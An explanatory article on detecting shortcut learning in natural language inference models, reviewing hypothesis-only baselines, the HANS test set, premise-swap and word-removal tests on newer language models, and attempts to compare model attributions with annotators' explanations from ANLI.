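# Detecting shortcut learning in language models by comparing their decisions with the reasoning people expect

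## Shortcuts, natural language inference, and the idea of using human expectations

Shortcut learning happens when a machine learning model gets right answers by relying on a cue that merely accompanies them in its training data, instead of learning the task its designers intended. The cue is called a *shortcut*, and a model that relies on it fails on data where the cue no longer predicts the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neural network that can seem to recognise cows well but miss a cow on a beach, because most of the cows in its training photographs stood on grass and detecting grass was enough.

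Ordinary testing tends to miss this. Developers usually split one collection of data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other, so the test photographs show the same sort of cow on the same sort of grass. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, which gave reasonably good predictions.

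In a toy experiment from the same article, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would work on these pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Test pictures made the same way cannot show which rule the network learned. When the experimenters put the shapes in other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, so it must have learned position. A test on data where the regularities of the training data no longer hold is called an *out-of-distribution test*.

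The training pictures don't determine whether shape or position is the right rule. Which rule counts as intended is, in the article's words, "in the eye of the beholder", but people often have clear expectations, and for stars and moons they go by shape. This suggests a way to look for shortcuts in language models, the programs that process and produce text. If people's expectations help decide what counts as a shortcut, then comparing a record of those expectations with a measurement of what the model used might help find one.

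### The task and its datasets

Researchers have tried this idea mainly on *natural language inference* (NLI), a task about pairs of texts. The first text is the *premise* and the second the *hypothesis*, and the model has to choose one of three labels for the relation between them. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), which introduces a set of test pairs about negation, states the labels as truth conditions:

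- **Entailment:** if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true.
- **Contradiction:** if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be false.
- **Neutral:** if the premise is true, the hypothesis can be either, and the context does not settle which.

Applying these conditions requires some shared assumptions. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if both sentences are about the same boat, but are neutral if they could be about different boats.

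That example comes from Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They dealt with the problem by tying each pair to a single photograph. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), about 2,500 crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote one alternative caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, which produced 570,152 pairs. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

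Photo captions are short and concrete. To get more varied language, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept the procedure but took premises from ten genres of written and spoken English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. Their Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI) has 433,000 pairs from 387 workers. Its training set covers only five of the genres so that developers can also test a model on unfamiliar ones.

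For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a passage and a target label and asked them to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a trained NLI model would misclassify. When a worker succeeded, they also gave a reason for the model's error, and other workers checked the label. The team collected about 169,000 pairs over three rounds, each against a stronger model.

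### A shortcut in the data: negation

A worker who has to write false sentences for many captions can usually do it quickly by adding a "not". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example from SNLI. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", and the worker's contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Across the corpora, they found that words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicate contradiction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) analyses NLI data in which every pair containing "nobody is" is labelled a contradiction. Negation in general is a weaker indicator. Williams and colleagues report that 48% of the MultiNLI development pairs with negation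 are contradictions, compared with the third that an even split among the labels would give.

Other cues are harder to see than negation. Generic words like "animal" and "outdoors" signal entailment in SNLI, and Gururangan and colleagues point out that both words occur in the example answer about the two dogs, which may well have primed the workers. They also note that such words don't make any single pair faulty. The problem is that the words appear disproportionately often with one label, although even the most predictive ones are not very frequent.

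A model trained on such pairs can learn the rule that negation means contradiction. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses this as its first illustration of a shallow NLI rule, and the survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) lists it as a typical case of "lexical bias", a strong association between particular words and a label. Pairs that break the rule are easy to write. For example, "The shop is closed on Sundays" entails "The shop is not open on Sundays", but a model that follows the rule will answer contradiction because of the "not".

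The word "not" still matters for the right answer here, since the hypothesis would be false without it. A careful reader also uses "not", but together with "closed" and "open". The shortcut is to use it without checking it against the premise.

The general problem persists in newer models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that large language models rely on accidental links between sentence structure and subject area. The paper calls its results on GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because those models' training data could not be confirmed, and it does not examine reasoning models.

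### Plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose a model correctly labels the bamboo-stick pair a contradiction, but only because of the "not". Someone who sees only the label cannot tell why the model chose it. An explanation of the decision might help, but it can be good in two separate ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation that matches what people expected of the model is plausible even if the model reasoned differently.

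The example can be extended with a second program, trained on explanations that people have written for NLI pairs. Given the bamboo-stick pair and the label, it prints "A woman who is selling sticks takes money for them." Most readers would accept that because it is how they would have reasoned themselves. But the explanation is unfaithful, however plausible, because the first model never compared the selling with the money and the second program had learned only what human explanations look like. Jacovi and Goldberg cite text generators of this kind as a case where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. They think that confusing the two is dangerous, and imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning.

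People also give such explanations. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites cognitive science research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes experimenters had secretly manipulated.

The opposite combination, an account that is faithful but conflicts with what people expect, is the useful one for finding shortcuts. "The model answered contradiction because the hypothesis contains 'not'" would be a faithful account of the decision above, and a reader would find it a poor reason. Detecting shortcuts this way requires a faithful account to begin with, and people's approval cannot show that an account is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the account, and people who don't can only judge whether it sounds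 right.

### The argument from mismatch

Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) made the main attempt to compare models' decisions with the reasoning people expect, in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* They used the reasons given by ANLI's writers to work out which words people expected to influence a model, then compared these with the words that did. The argument below for treating a mismatch as a warning draws on their introduction.

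1. People do not expect models to use spurious cues, that is, cues that go with the right answer only through some accident of the data.
2. Researchers can record which parts of an input people expect a model to rely on.
3. Researchers can measure which parts the model did rely on.
4. So a mismatch between the expected and the actual parts is evidence that the model relied on a shortcut.

Prasad and colleagues make a weaker claim than the one in line 4. They write that models whose decisions agree with human expectations are "less likely" to be right for the wrong reasons. This leaves open how much we can conclude when a model's decisions disagree with those expectations.

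The two claims are connected, though. If shortcuts are rarer among decisions that match expectations than among decisions that do not, then learning of a mismatch must raise the probability of a shortcut at least a little. How much it does so follows from Bayes' rule. Write $S$ for "the model relied on a shortcut" and $M$ for "there is a mismatch":

$$\frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(\text{not } S \mid M)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(M \mid \text{not } S)}$$

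The result depends on the last fraction, whose denominator is easy to forget. Suppose 20 of 100 decisions rely on a shortcut, and 18 of those 20 show a mismatch. If 8 of the other 80 decisions also show a mismatch, then 18 of 26 mismatches are shortcuts, or 69%, and the warning is useful. If 48 of the other 80 do, the share is 18 of 66, or 27%, hardly more than the 20% we would have guessed without the method. Agreement would still make a shortcut "less likely" in both cases. Line 4 therefore assumes little if it only claims which way the evidence points, but quite a lot if it claims that the method is a usable detector.

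The test's reliability then depends on how often a mismatch arises for some reason other than a shortcut, which can happen if any of the first three premises is false.

Premise 1 is about what people expect from models, but Prasad and colleagues support it by citing McCoy and colleagues, who studied the rules that models adopt. The premise may also not hold for ANLI's writers, who spent their working time looking for a model's weaknesses and might well have come to expect it to rely on surface cues. If they did, a model that used such a cue would match their expectations, and the method would not detect the shortcut. Researchers first test this premise when they read the expectations that the writers recorded. Experiments in which people predict a model's answers test it in a different way.

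The recording step also tests premise 2. Writers explain their reasons in a sentence or two of ordinary English, but the comparison needs a score for each word of the input. A writer who leaves a word out of a short explanation may still consider it important.

Premise 3 is tested when researchers measure which words the model relied on. They cannot observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. If the measurement is unfaithful, a mismatch may reflect measurement error rather than the model's reasoning.

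The inference in line 4 could fail even if all three premises were true. A model might rely on a good clue that nobody thought to mention, in which case the mismatch would not indicate a shortcut. It might also rely on the word people expected but use it badly, as with the "not" in the bamboo-stick pair, and then there would be a shortcut but no mismatch to reveal it. Checking how often either happens requires evidence of shortcuts that does not come from comparing lists of words. Tests of behaviour provide such evidence, for example by training a model on hypotheses alone, or by giving it pairs on which a suspected shortcut leads to the wrong label, as McCoy and colleagues did with their test set HANS.

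## How shortcut reliance is shown by testing behaviour

In a behavioural test, the experimenter looks only at a model's answers. The experimenter withholds or replaces part of the input, or writes new inputs, and checks whether the answers change as they should.

### Guessing the label without the premise

An NLI label describes a relation between two texts, so a program that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone, using only which words and pairs of adjacent words occur. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it was correct on 53.9% of pairs in familiar genres and 52.3% in unfamiliar ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

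Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten NLI datasets with a neural network. The network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six datasets, including SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%), but no more accurate on the other four. None of those four used hypotheses that workers had written to fit a given label, as SNLI and MultiNLI did.

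To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues computed how often each word $w$ goes with each label $l$:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

A value near 1 means that the word almost always appears with that label. In the SNLI hypotheses counted, the value for contradiction is 1 for "Nobody" and 0.88 for "sleeping", which is not a negation. SNLI's photo captions mostly describe people doing things, and a worker can contradict nearly any activity by writing that the person is asleep. Hypothesis length is also a cue. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, probably because workers add details to make a sentence uncertain.

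But a model can also have legitimate grounds for guessing a label from the hypothesis alone. One of the ten datasets asks whether a participant in an event had some property, such as being aware of the event. The hypothesis-only model got 86.6% of these right, compared with 80.6% for the best published model that used both texts. It correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which anyone could do without reading the premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias from an accidental pattern in the data, because the model is using something true about the world.

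### Whether a model with both texts uses the cue

A high hypothesis-only score shows that the data contain a cue, but not that a model trained on both texts uses it, because the hypothesis-only program is a different model that was given only the hypothesis.

Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets into "easy" pairs, which a classifier that saw only the hypothesis had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had got wrong. They then tested three strong natural language inference models of the time on both groups. On SNLI, the best model got 93.4% of the easy pairs right but 72.7% of the hard ones. On MultiNLI pairs from genres seen in training, it got 87.6% of the easy pairs right and 64.1% of the hard ones. The team concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

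The split may not support so strong a conclusion. The hard pairs are by definition the ones the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a model that used only the same cues would also have got nearly all of them wrong, but this model got most of them right. The easy pairs may also be easier for a model that does compare the texts. If a man is riding a bicycle in the premise and sleeping in the hypothesis, the word "sleeping" is enough to predict the label, but the contradiction is also obvious from comparing the two.

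In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) use a thought experiment to argue that the presence of a cue in the training data doesn't prove that a model relies on it. Suppose someone learns a task from examples that happen to contain giveaways. If the teacher removes the relevant context, the learner has to use the giveaways, but with the full examples the same learner may well learn to do the task properly.

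The researchers then tested this on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they further trained on SNLI. They picked test pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain a cue. They left each hypothesis unchanged and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field. In the rewritten premise, she sits on the ox in the Sahara, so the correct label is entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would still answer contradiction.

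RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI pairs right, averaged over the six possible changes of label. It scored 90% when the correct label changed from contradiction to entailment but only 42% when it changed from neutral to entailment, although the article describes its accuracy as consistently above 70%. It scored about 75% on another 300 items from a related task, in which the model judges whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. On a small cluster of these items it stayed highly confident in the old label, which Srikanth and Rudinger attribute to strong cues overriding the context.

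The title's "they don't" is too strong for the article's own numbers, since the model mostly used the premise but sometimes seems not to have. The article's more careful wording is that hypothesis-only results are "agnostic warning signs", enough to suspect that a model ignores the premise but not enough to prove it.

Rewriting premises by hand is slow, so *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automates it. The test starts from pairs that the model labelled entailment or contradiction, replaces each premise with one drawn at random from another pair, and counts how often the answer changes. The answer should change because two unrelated sentences are nearly always neutral towards each other. When Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs from each of three NLI datasets by hand, the model's original label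 was wrong for every pair. If the SNLI hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" follows a premise about a barking dog, a model that uses the premise should answer neutral, but one that treats negation as a sign of contradiction will still answer contradiction.

Deleting the premise would be simpler, but a model trained only on pairs of texts has no training on single texts, so its answer might just reflect how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

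Elazar and colleagues ran the test on 15 models and ten datasets, some for tasks other than NLI. They found that reliance on a partial input depends mainly on the data, and that models do not always use a cue in the data. GPT-3, an early large language model, relied less on the full input as they added worked examples to its prompt, even though its accuracy on ordinary test data rose. A developer who checked only accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

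The swap also gives a result for a single decision, which is needed to count how many mismatches with human expectations are shortcuts. But it detects only one kind of shortcut. The test would count a model as attentive even if it answers entailment whenever the two texts share most of their words. The new premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so this model would change its answer after nearly every swap.

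### HANS: pairs on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer

McCoy and colleagues built the test set HANS to detect this reliance on overlap. They suspected that NLI models use three heuristics that often give the right label but are not valid inferences.

| Heuristic | Answer entailment whenever ... | A pair where this is right | A pair where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." / "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." |
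| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." / "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran." / "The actor slept." | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." |

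Each heuristic in the table is a special case of the one above it.

MultiNLI's training data gave good reason to expect models to learn these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in it that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 may do little to discourage the heuristic, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly by learning that such a negation means contradiction, and still apply the overlap rule to everything else.

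HANS consists of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Each heuristic has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs per template. McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible, because otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" without using the premise. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions, so that a model would not fail just because the construction was new to it. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and McCoy and colleagues counted an answer of neutral or contradiction as non-entailment.

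Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best, did well on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, they got nearly all the entailment pairs right. On the pairs where the heuristics fail, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. Such low scores are stronger evidence of shortcut reliance than scores near 50% would have been. A model that only had trouble with the sentences would guess, but these models consistently gave the wrong answer that the heuristics predict.

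BERT did somewhat better than the other models on two of the heuristics, but unevenly. It got 39% right when the premise joined two people with "and" (premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor"), and 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object (premise "The judge called the lawyer", hypothesis "The lawyer called the judge").

The pairs may simply be hard. Crowdworkers got 76% of a sample right, well below the 92% that people from the same pool had scored on MultiNLI, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so their errors don't seem to come from the heuristics.

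McCoy and colleagues think BERT's failures came mostly from its training data. Earlier research had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed for the swapped pairs but had not learned to use it for inference. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy hardly changed (84.1% before and 84.4% after). However, the improvement did not always extend to sentence types missing from the added pairs. When the only passive sentences in the added data were labelled non-entailment, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences whose correct label was entailment. It may have replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

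HANS gives a score that doesn't depend on anyone's explanations, and Prasad and colleagues later compared it with their alignment scores. But somebody has to suspect a heuristic before they can write pairs that break it. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often discover such flaws by chance or intuition, and argue that reliable methods for examining a model's internals could find them without hand-made test sets. They cite Srikanth and Rudinger's result as a sign that behavioural evaluation alone often cannot determine what a model understands. That may be too pessimistic about this dispute, since Elazar and colleagues made progress on it with another behavioural test. Lee and colleagues also judge that none of the four families of internal methods they compare yet meets all their standards.

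### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, look for shortcuts without deciding in advance what they are. Their method needs a model, data like those it was trained on, and out-of-distribution data for the same task. It starts by reducing an input to the few words that hold the model's answer in place:

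1. An attribution method scores how much each word contributed to the answer.
2. The program masks the words one at a time, starting with the least important, and asks the model for a label after each step.
3. When the label changes, the program goes back one step. The words still visible are the *trigger*, and the trigger together with the label is a candidate shortcut.

A negative review, for instance, might reduce to "don't like", giving the candidate rule that "don't" and "like" together mean negative. Plenty of such rules are sensible, so the method needs a way to pick out the harmful ones. Haraguchi and colleagues first measure how regularly the model follows a rule on the out-of-distribution data. For a trigger $\mathbf{w}$ and a label $l$, this *generality* is

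$$g = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of inputs containing } \mathbf{w} \text{ that the model labels } l}{\text{number of inputs containing } \mathbf{w}}$$

Haraguchi and colleagues count a rule as a shortcut if $g$ is above 50, if more than 70% of the model's $l$ answers to familiar inputs containing the trigger are right, and if the model's F1 score is at least five points lower on out-of-distribution inputs containing the trigger than on out-of-distribution inputs in general. The F1 score penalises both wrong and missed uses of a label. They deliberately avoid asking people whether a rule is reasonable, because people can misjudge which rules are irrational and because judging them takes a lot of work.

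For NLI, Haraguchi and colleagues examined a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and used ANLI as the out-of-distribution data. Their search recovered the familiar rule that "not" in the hypothesis means contradiction. When the model applied this rule on MultiNLI, it was right 94.5% of the time. On ANLI, its F1 score was 77.8 overall but 55.6 points lower for pairs with "not" in the hypothesis. The drop for the similar "never" rule was only 9.0 points, even though the model followed that rule more consistently (80% of the time against 55%). How consistently a model follows a rule is therefore a poor guide to how much the rule hurts performance. The search also found rules that they describe as previously unknown, such as "soon" meaning neutral, which had a drop of 6.5 points.

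A drop in accuracy on pairs that contain a word doesn't prove that the word caused the errors. ANLI's writers were trying to fool a model, and pairs with "not" may be harder for other reasons. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't validate the shortcuts they find, because nobody knows the model's true reasoning. The method also finds only shortcuts based on particular words or combinations of words, so it would miss the overlap heuristics in HANS.

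### Removing words from the input of newer models

The models in these experiments were all trained on NLI data or, like GPT-3, are now several generations old. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4o, alongside older models trained for the task. They removed classes of words, such as all nouns, from both texts and measured how much performance remained. Without nouns, the hypothesis about the bamboo seller becomes "A is not taking for any of her". A person could hardly judge this hypothesis, but it still contains the word "not".

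Raw accuracy would make systems hard to compare, because they start from different levels and even guessing gets a third of three-label pairs right. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore report the share of above-chance performance that a system retains:

$$R = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on intact inputs, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is the score after the change, and $c$ is the score from guessing. A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scored 87.8% on intact pairs and 72.8% when the nouns were removed. With $c = 33.3$, $R$ is $100 \times (72.8 - 33.3) / (87.8 - 33.3)$, or about 72, which means the model kept nearly three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

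Results for large language models need a further correction, because damaged inputs push the models towards a single answer. When nouns were removed from MultiNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 87% of the pairs the same label. It retained only 22% by raw accuracy, but 49% after Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted its average preference for each label. They make this correction wherever they have a language model's answer scores.

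All the systems that answer without first writing out their reasoning retained 36% to 72% on MultiNLI without nouns, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference; the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 retained 68% and 70% on MultiNLI.

This gap is consistent with MultiNLI containing cues that ANLI's adversarial writing removed, but memorisation could also explain it. MultiNLI is old and widely copied, and a model that met its pairs during training might recognise them even with words missing. To check this for OLMo, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of the preceding version, OLMo 2. They found 21% of MultiNLI's premises there but over 70% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds, the opposite of what we would expect if memorisation caused the gap. Pairs whose premises appeared in the data were also no more robust than the rest. Another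 possible cause is that ANLI's questions depend more on names and figures. The article's results give some support to this, since removing only the numerals left Qwen3.8-27B with 97% on MultiNLI but 68% on ANLI.

New test items deal with both problems better than the old benchmarks. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models then wrote hypotheses for each sentence in two styles. One followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. The final set has 368 items: 168 in MultiNLI's style, 148 without the cues, and 52 pairs taken from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

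All eight models retained more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items when the nouns were missing. If the cues are responsible, this advantage should disappear when the cue words are removed. The experimenters checked this by keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no", "never" and other function words. The bamboo hypothesis would become "woman is taking money sticks", which keeps the topic but loses the negation. The advantage reversed in all seven models that they tested this way.

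| Words left in the input | Retained, MultiNLI style | Retained, without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Memorisation cannot explain this pattern, and a general difficulty with missing words would not produce the reversal. The pattern is the best evidence here that current models can use the old cues. However, most of the items have a label from only one volunteer, and the hypotheses written without cues are longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. The evidence from MultiNLI itself is also less consistent. Three of the models lost less on pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve, and this advantage reversed when only nouns and verbs were left, but the models accessed through outside providers did not show the same pattern.

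Prior knowledge, rather than a shortcut, can explain why a model keeps most of its performance when the evidence is removed. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, five language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passages. A classifier given only the questions found no useful cue in them, so the models were most likely relying on prior knowledge of biology.

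Removing words also has the limitation that Srikanth and Rudinger found in hypothesis-only tests. A model that relies on "not" when the nouns are missing may still compare the two texts when the nouns are present. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact items without cues, so they can evidently make these inferences without the cues. They could be answering intact MultiNLI pairs by using the cues or by comparing the texts, and the score would look the same.

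Grok 4.7, the only model in the experiment that reasons before it answers, did not show the gap between the benchmarks. Without nouns it retained 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, whereas every other system retained at least 1.5 times as much on MultiNLI as on ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution because this is one model, tested on 400 items per task, and its provider does not return the answer scores needed to correct for a preferred label. On the new items, Grok's results looked more like those of the other systems. It retained 50% on items in MultiNLI's style and 42% on items without the cues.

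## Recording what people expect a model to rely on

Prasad and colleagues proposed a comparison that needs a score for how much people expect each word to influence the model. ANLI has only its writers' short explanations, so the researchers had to convert these into numbers.

### What the annotators explained

ANLI's writers gave an explanation only when they had fooled the model, saying why the label was right and why the model might have got it wrong. The recorded expectations therefore cover only examples the model got wrong, which limits what can be concluded when its decisions don't match them.

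For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), an expert labelled ANLI's 3,200 development pairs by the reasoning they require. About 41% of the first-round pairs required reasoning about numbers, but only 20% of the third-round pairs did. According to the paper, writers in the first round tried to fool a large BERT model, and writers in later rounds tried to fool groups of large RoBERTa models that had also trained on earlier rounds. Williams and colleagues suggest that tricks with numbers stopped working once the models had trained on them, although the third round also took its passages from more varied sources.

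So the writers seem to have adapted to the particular model they worked with. Prasad and colleagues assume that the explanations do not describe expectations about specific models, and use the same explanations to score eight models. One of these is a simple bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and which no ANLI writer worked with.

In other collections of explanations, people explain labels without considering how a model would decide. The best known is e-SNLI, a 2018 extension of SNLI by Camburu and colleagues. Its workers saw labeled pairs, highlighted the words that justified each label, and wrote an explanation. The highlighted words are called a *human rationale*. For the bamboo-stick pair, a worker might highlight "selling" and "not taking money" and explain that sellers take money. Prasad and colleagues chose ANLI because its writers had to explain the model's error as well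 as the label, and because trying to fool a model encourages people to think about how it decides.

ANLI's writers did this at least some of the time. Williams and colleagues looked at the most frequent words in the explanations. Writers often called the model the "system", probably because the task was titled "Beat the System". They also often used words for mental states, such as "think", "know" and "confused", and hedges such as "probably", "may" and "could". Williams and colleagues take the hedges to mean that the writers knew their human expectations might bias their explanations.

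But some of these words may have a simpler source. In one ANLI item, the passage mentions a politician whose brother is a novelist, and the hypothesis says the brother is also a politician. The label is neutral because, as the writer explains, "we do not know if the brother is also a politician". Here "know" refers to the reader, not the model. The three explanations that Williams and colleagues print beside their items all give reasons only for the label. Three are too few to estimate how common this is, but Prasad and colleagues also describe the explanations as a mixture of reasons for the label and reasons for the error.

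Writers' explanations of why the model erred can add shortcuts to the record of what people expect. If a writer thinks the model was misled by a word that appears in both texts and names that word in the explanation, the word counts as expected and the method will miss the shortcut. Word frequencies can't show how many explanations do this, though the frequent use of "confused" suggests that some do.

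### Three ways to turn an explanation into word scores

Prasad and colleagues call their scores "oracle importance" because they treat the human explanations as the truth to compare models against. They computed this *expected importance* in three ways. One real ANLI item can illustrate all three.

The passage describes Eduard Schulte, a German industrialist who "was one of the first to warn the Allies" about the Holocaust. In the hypothesis, he is "the only person to warn the Allies of the atrocities of the Nazis". The label is contradiction because "one of the first" conflicts with "only", but the model predicted neutral. The writer explained that Schulte is "not the only person to warn the Allies about the atrocities" of the Nazis.

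**The hard measure** looks for words that the input and the explanation share. For a word $x_i$ of the input and an explanation $e$,

$$I^H(x_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i \text{ occurs in } e \text{ and is not a stop word} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Stop words are very common words, such as "the" and "of". Prasad and colleagues took their list from NLTK, a widely used programming library, whose standard English list also contains "only", "not" and "no".

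In the Schulte hypothesis, "person", "warn", "Allies", "atrocities" and "Nazis" score 1. "Only" scores 0 because it is a stop word. In the passage, "one" and "first" score 0 because the writer did not repeat them. The words that determine the label therefore all score 0, and the words that score 1 mostly indicate the topic. A model that merely looked for words shared by the two texts, such as "warn" and "Allies", would fit these scores better than one that compared "only" with "one of the first".

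Unless the researchers edited it, the stop list also prevents the hard measure from recording that anyone expects a model to use "not", the best-known cue in NLI data. A model that used "not" properly would then appear to differ from what people expect.

**The soft measure** is meant to deal with synonyms, paraphrases and pronouns, which the hard measure misses. (The writer's "he" refers to Schulte, for example, but "Schulte" scores 0.) It uses a second model, which reads the explanation together with the passage and hypothesis:

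1. The researchers took 19,043 training pairs that had explanations. They presented each pair twice, once with its own explanation and once with an explanation of some other pair.
2. The second model learned to give the NLI label and to decide whether the explanation belonged to the pair. With three labels and two possible decisions, there are six answers. For the Schulte pair with its own explanation, the right answer is "contradiction, matching". With the explanation about the novelist brother, it is "contradiction, not matching".
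3. The researchers then used integrated gradients, an attribution method, to score how much each word of the pair influenced the second model's output for the right answer.

In symbols, with $m'$ for the second model and $y'$ for the right one of the six answers,

$$I^S(x_i) = \left| \mathrm{IG}_{m'}(x, e, y')_i \right|$$

The bars remove the sign, so a word that pushed the model away from the answer counts as much as one that pushed it towards the answer.

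A model that has to connect the explanation with the pair might learn that "not the only person" refers to "one of the first". But it could also do well by using simpler cues, such as whether the same names occur in the explanation and the pair, or whether the explanation contains a phrase like "we do not know", which would often indicate the neutral label. The second model could therefore have shortcuts of its own, and the soft measure would record them as human expectations.

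Some of the second models barely learned the task. Prasad and colleagues trained one for each type of model they wanted to score, and say these did at least as well as the original three-label models. This is roughly true of the six pretrained models, which were the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA (a similar model). With explanations, RoBERTa-large chose the right one of six answers 74.21% of the time, compared with 55.37% on the ordinary three-answer task. BERT-base did slightly worse with explanations (44.85% against 48.02%), although six answers are harder to guess from than three.

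The soft scores for the two weakest model types can contain hardly any information about what the writers expected, because both types did little better than chance. The recurrent network, an older design that reads words in sequence, got 20.97% right, and the bag-of-words model got 18.70%. Random guessing among six answers would get 16.7%.

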